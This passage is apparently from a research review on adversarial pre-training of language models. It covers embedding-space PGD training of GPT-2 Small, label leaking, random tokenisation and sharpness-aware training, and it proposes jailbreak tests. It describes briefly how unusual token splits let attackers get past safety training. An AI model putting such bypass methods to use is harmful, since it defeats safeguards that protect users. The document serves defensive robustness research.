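$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first is the loss on the ordinary text, and the second is the loss on the same text under attack. The two count equally when α is 0.5, and the ordinary text counts four times as much as the attacked text when α is 0.2.

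The attack runs ten steps of PGD on the token embeddings. The limit is 5, 7.5 or 10% of the average embedding length, and each step is a quarter of that limit. Every token gets its own shift, but the attack computes the shifts together, so small changes across a passage can add up.

Elimadi measures robustness by how much the loss rises under attack, in nats, the unit for loss calculated with the natural logarithm. Each extra nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7. The average rise was 1.642 nats for the ordinary copy and 0.362 for the most robust one. If both copies gave the right token a probability of 50% before the attack, rises of that size would lower it to about 10% in the ordinary copy and 35% in the most robust one.

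| Attack size | α | Loss added by the ten-step attack | Difference between one-step and ten-step attacks | Name task | Number task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.642 | 0.907 | 99.6% | 0.671 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.153 | 99.4% | 0.609 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.087 | 99.5% | 0.559 |
| 7.5% | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.104 | 99.4% | 0.584 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.057 | 99.4% | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.079 | 99.5% | 0.554 |
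| 10% | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.041 | 99.4% | 0.442 |

The fourth column shows the check for catastrophic overfitting, which the ordinary copy didn't have to pass. Two of the adversarially trained copies exceeded the limit of 0.10, one of them only slightly.

In the name task, the model must track who is doing what. After "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", the next word should be "Anna". The model is right if it scores that name above the other one, so guessing would get 50%. All seven copies got at least 99.4% of 1,000 such sentences right, compared with 99.7% for the original GPT-2 Small. Scores this close to the maximum rule out serious damage to the skill, but not a small decline.

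The number task did show a decline. In this task, the model reads a sentence that gives the year something began, and has to complete the year it ended. After "The strike lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", any number above 41 makes sense. The score is the probability the model gives to possible numbers minus the probability it gives to impossible ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The original model scored 0.706, the ordinary copy 0.671 and the most robust copy 0.442. If the two copies put all their probability on two-digit numbers, these scores would mean that the ordinary copy gave 84% to possible years and the most robust copy gave 72%.

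The loss of skill grew faster than the gain in robustness. Training with the 5% attack and equal weights removed 70% of the added loss, and the number score fell by 0.112. The strongest setting removed another 8%, but the score fell by 0.229, about twice as much. One possible reason for the fall, which Elimadi did not test, is that neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings. If an attack can make 41 look like 45, a model that has to predict well despite the attack may learn to depend less on the exact number.

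The robustness figures are also limited because Elimadi tested with the same ten-step attack used in training, and the overfitting check compares that attack with a weaker one. A test with, say, a hundred steps and several random starts would be more convincing. The figures measure only how much an attack raises the loss, so a model could look robust while predicting ordinary text worse, and the comparison of the seven copies doesn't include the losses on ordinary text that would show this. The adversarially trained copies also used nearly nine times as much computation as the ordinary one, though more ordinary training would be unlikely to produce a difference this large.

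### Fewer features

In the August 2026 paper on toy networks, Elimadi found that adversarial training removes fragile features, which suggests that GPT-2 Small may have lost such features too. The toy networks had to represent 30 strong features, with values of up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values of up to 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped all the weak features and kept all the strong ones at each of the four levels of sparsity (how rarely a feature appears) tested. At two of those levels, an ordinary network kept all 100 features.

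Elimadi's explanation is that the network does better without a feature the attacker can easily flip, because such a feature adds to the loss and disturbs the other features it overlaps with.

The setup of this experiment made the result very likely. With the paper's settings, the attacker could change an input by a total distance of about five to seven times the largest value of a weak feature, so a network gained little by keeping those features. A less one-sided experiment gave all 100 features the same range of values, and the adversarially trained networks still dropped more of them than ordinary networks did. Both experiments used a one-step attack.

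The results on GPT-2 Small fit this account but don't confirm it. Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into separate features, on the ordinary copy and the most robust one. On the name task, the robust copy used 1,196 features, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary copy. On the number task, the robust copy used 36% fewer, but that may only be because it was worse at the task. These counts cover only the features active on particular sentences, so they can't show how many features the whole model represents or whether the missing ones were fragile.

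Elimadi also searched for the smallest part of each network that could do the name task. Each network has 32,491 connections between its components. Reproducing 95% of the full model's performance took about 2,000 connections in the robust copy and 16,000 in the ordinary one. At 85%, both needed about 1,000, and at 70% the ordinary copy needed fewer. A second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, gave a similar result at 95%, with 2,000 connections in the robust copy and 8,000 in the ordinary one.

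This suggests another possible use for adversarial pre-training, since robust models might be easier to inspect for hidden faults. So far the evidence comes from simple tasks in one small model.

### The attempt from scratch

All seven copies had already finished ordinary pre-training. Training from scratch would have been a better test of early attacks, but when Elimadi tried it on 9.9 billion tokens, even the model trained without attacks got only 55.4% on the name task. That model had no skill for attacks to damage or preserve, so Elimadi could not make the planned comparison. The failure is therefore not evidence against adversarial pre-training.

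The adversarial version failed in a more informative way. It was trained against a one-step attack and collapsed under ten-step PGD, with a loss of 24.70 nats. Its loss of 1.20 under the one-step attack is also suspiciously low, since it corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 30%. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model with the same vocabulary on about 7 billion tokens of web text. Its loss on ordinary text was about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%. Elimadi's model was larger, but its size can't explain why it predicted so much better while under attack.

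The attack had probably revealed the correct next tokens to the model. The attacker chooses the shift to raise the loss on the true next token, so the shift's direction depends on that token. When the attack takes only one step, the shift may be simple enough for the model to infer the token from it. Researchers have seen this in image models and call it label leaking. A model that learned to do this for one kind of attack would have no protection against a different kind.

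If that explanation is right, it supports ALUM's choice of target, because ALUM's attack changes the model's output without using the true token and so can't leak it. The ten-step runs on GPT-2 Small show no obvious leak, since the attack still raised their loss. A smaller leak could still make the models look more robust than they are, and an attack that doesn't use the true token could help check for this.

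A single failed run can't show that one-step attacks never work on text, and a smaller step might have avoided the problem. Elimadi reports no ten-step run from scratch, which would have used about as much computation as ordinary training on 86 billion tokens.

### Random tokens and learned noise

Other researchers have disturbed the training text without attacking the model. Steger and colleagues varied how they split words into tokens. The program that does this, a tokeniser, normally splits a given word the same way every time. "Revolution" might be one token, but the vocabulary may also allow "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Such splits are rare in ordinary training, and Steger and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can use them to get past safety training without changing a letter of the request. The attacker must be able to send the model tokens rather than text, for example by running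 an open model on their own computer.

The team pre-trained their small model from scratch with random splits, either one for every ten tokens or one for every two. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about spelling, such as whether "salt" contains an "e". The attack searched for splits of the question that made the model choose a wrong answer. The table shows the accuracy on one set of questions. When the team fine-tuned with random splits, they chose the splits differently and used a rate of one per token.

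| Random splits in pre-training | Random splits in fine-tuning | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 62% | 7% |
| One per ten tokens | No | 73% | 27% |
| None | Yes | 74% | 43% |
| One per ten tokens | Yes | 82% | 62% |
| One per two tokens | Yes | 86% | 71% |

The models in the last three rows had the same number of pre-training steps and the same late treatment, a comparison that most work on early training lacks. Those with random splits in pre-training did much better under attack. Part of the gain comes from better spelling, since accuracy without an attack also rose. But the attack lowered accuracy by 31 points for the model with only late treatment, and by 15 to 20 points for those that also had random splits.

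If a developer can use random splits at only one stage, fine-tuning looks like the better choice, and Steger and colleagues recommend using them there. Random splits in fine-tuning gave more protection here, and they also worked on a Llama model with a billion parameters and ordinary pre-training. After normal fine-tuning, the attack cut that model's accuracy on another set of spelling questions from 94% to 6.1%. After fine-tuning with random splits, the model still got 69.6% right under attack.

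In pre-training, the higher rate of random splits raised perplexity on normally split text from 29.8 to 53.1 and lowered accuracy on four general tests by about 2 to 5 points. Some of the rise in perplexity comes from the model having to allow for unusual splits of the next word, not from a loss of understanding. On text with one random split for every two tokens, perplexity fell from 474.7 to 30.3.

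Random splits probably help because an ordinary model handles them badly. Random shifts of the embeddings usually do little damage, so a model has less to learn from them. Steger and colleagues' method also doesn't search for the current model's weak points. It may protect against unusual tokens, but there is no reason to expect it to stop a jailbreak written in normal tokens.

*Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed random noise with noise that a second network learns to produce. This network takes the text so far and random numbers as input, and outputs shifts to the embeddings. It is trained jointly with the language model on the same objective, whereas an attacker would work against the model. The goal is better prediction on unfamiliar kinds of text.

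Cen and colleagues present this as a pre-training method, but their experiments on real text started from models that had already finished pre-training. They froze the models' weights, trained small added parts on WikiText-2, and then measured perplexity on other text. On a collection of web pages, perplexity was lower with learned noise than with ordinary training: 104 versus 226 for OPT, 99 versus 156 for Qwen3, and 66 versus 110 for GPT-Neo.

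These gains are hard to attribute to the noise. The comparison models updated all their weights, with learning rates 40 to 100 times higher, so they may have lost more of their ability to predict other kinds of text. In one case, plain random noise did almost as well, giving GPT-Neo a perplexity of 68. Cen and colleagues did not test any attacks, so their results have little bearing on adversarial pre-training.

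In a smaller experiment, *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) added a term to the training of small story-writing models. The term depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, which is the gradient an attacker would follow. Most versions still wrote fluently, but one became confused and repetitive.

### Disturbing the weights

Sharpness-aware training has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but it disturbs the model's weights rather than its input:

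$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\nu)$$

Here ν is a small change to the weights θ, and ρ limits its size. The goal is to find weights at which the loss stays low even after a damaging change. This might help prevent later training from erasing what a model learned earlier, since fine-tuning also changes the weights.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested this idea on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model. A short mid-training phase with the method reduced how much the model forgot when it later trained on two sets of mathematics data or on general instructions, but not when it later trained on music data. The paper leaves reinforcement learning for future work. The results also don't show whether resistance to attacks would last longer, but a researcher could combine the two methods by perturbing both the embeddings and the weights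 in mid-training.

### The missing jailbreak test

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that attacks a generative language model during pre-training and then tests it against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The searches covered adversarial pre-training and continual pre-training with either threat, embedding-space PGD in next-token training, and methods like ALUM applied to models that generate text. They did not include news sites or company blogs, and a laboratory could have run such a test without publishing it.

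Elimadi's result can't replace this test. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) considers embedding attacks as a quick way to estimate how well a model would resist realistic attacks. But to estimate resistance to jailbreaks, the embedding attack would have to aim at a harmful answer, and Elimadi's did not.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, PGD training did not reliably protect text-scoring models from inserted content, which is another reason to doubt that it would help against prompt injection. The paper also examines training on inserted content directly, and a combined method that adds token swaps and paraphrases. A pre-training experiment could use either approach.

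A first test could use much less compute than the Nemotron experiments. Researchers could train two copies of a finished one-billion-parameter base model on a billion more tokens, applying a ten-step attack to one copy during training, then give both the same safety training and try to jailbreak them. One modern processor could train the attacked copy in a few days, but the test would cover only the end of pre-training.

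Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with a billion parameters each in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 25 mixtures of pre-training data and pre-trained three models on each mixture from different random seeds. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, again with different seeds, and measured how often every resulting model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt.

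Two models from the same pre-training run had very similar weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 across the prompts. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models had different pre-training seeds but the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data differed too. Chang and colleagues also compared 91 jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in only 27% of pairs with different pre-training seeds, compared with 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds.

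If researchers pre-trained one model with attacks and another without, they could therefore mistake a difference caused by the random seed for an effect of the attacks, especially if they tried only a few jailbreaks. Starting both models from the same base model, as Elimadi did, should remove much of this variation. The researchers would still have to repeat the comparison with base models from several pre-training runs to find out whether the result holds for more than one base model.
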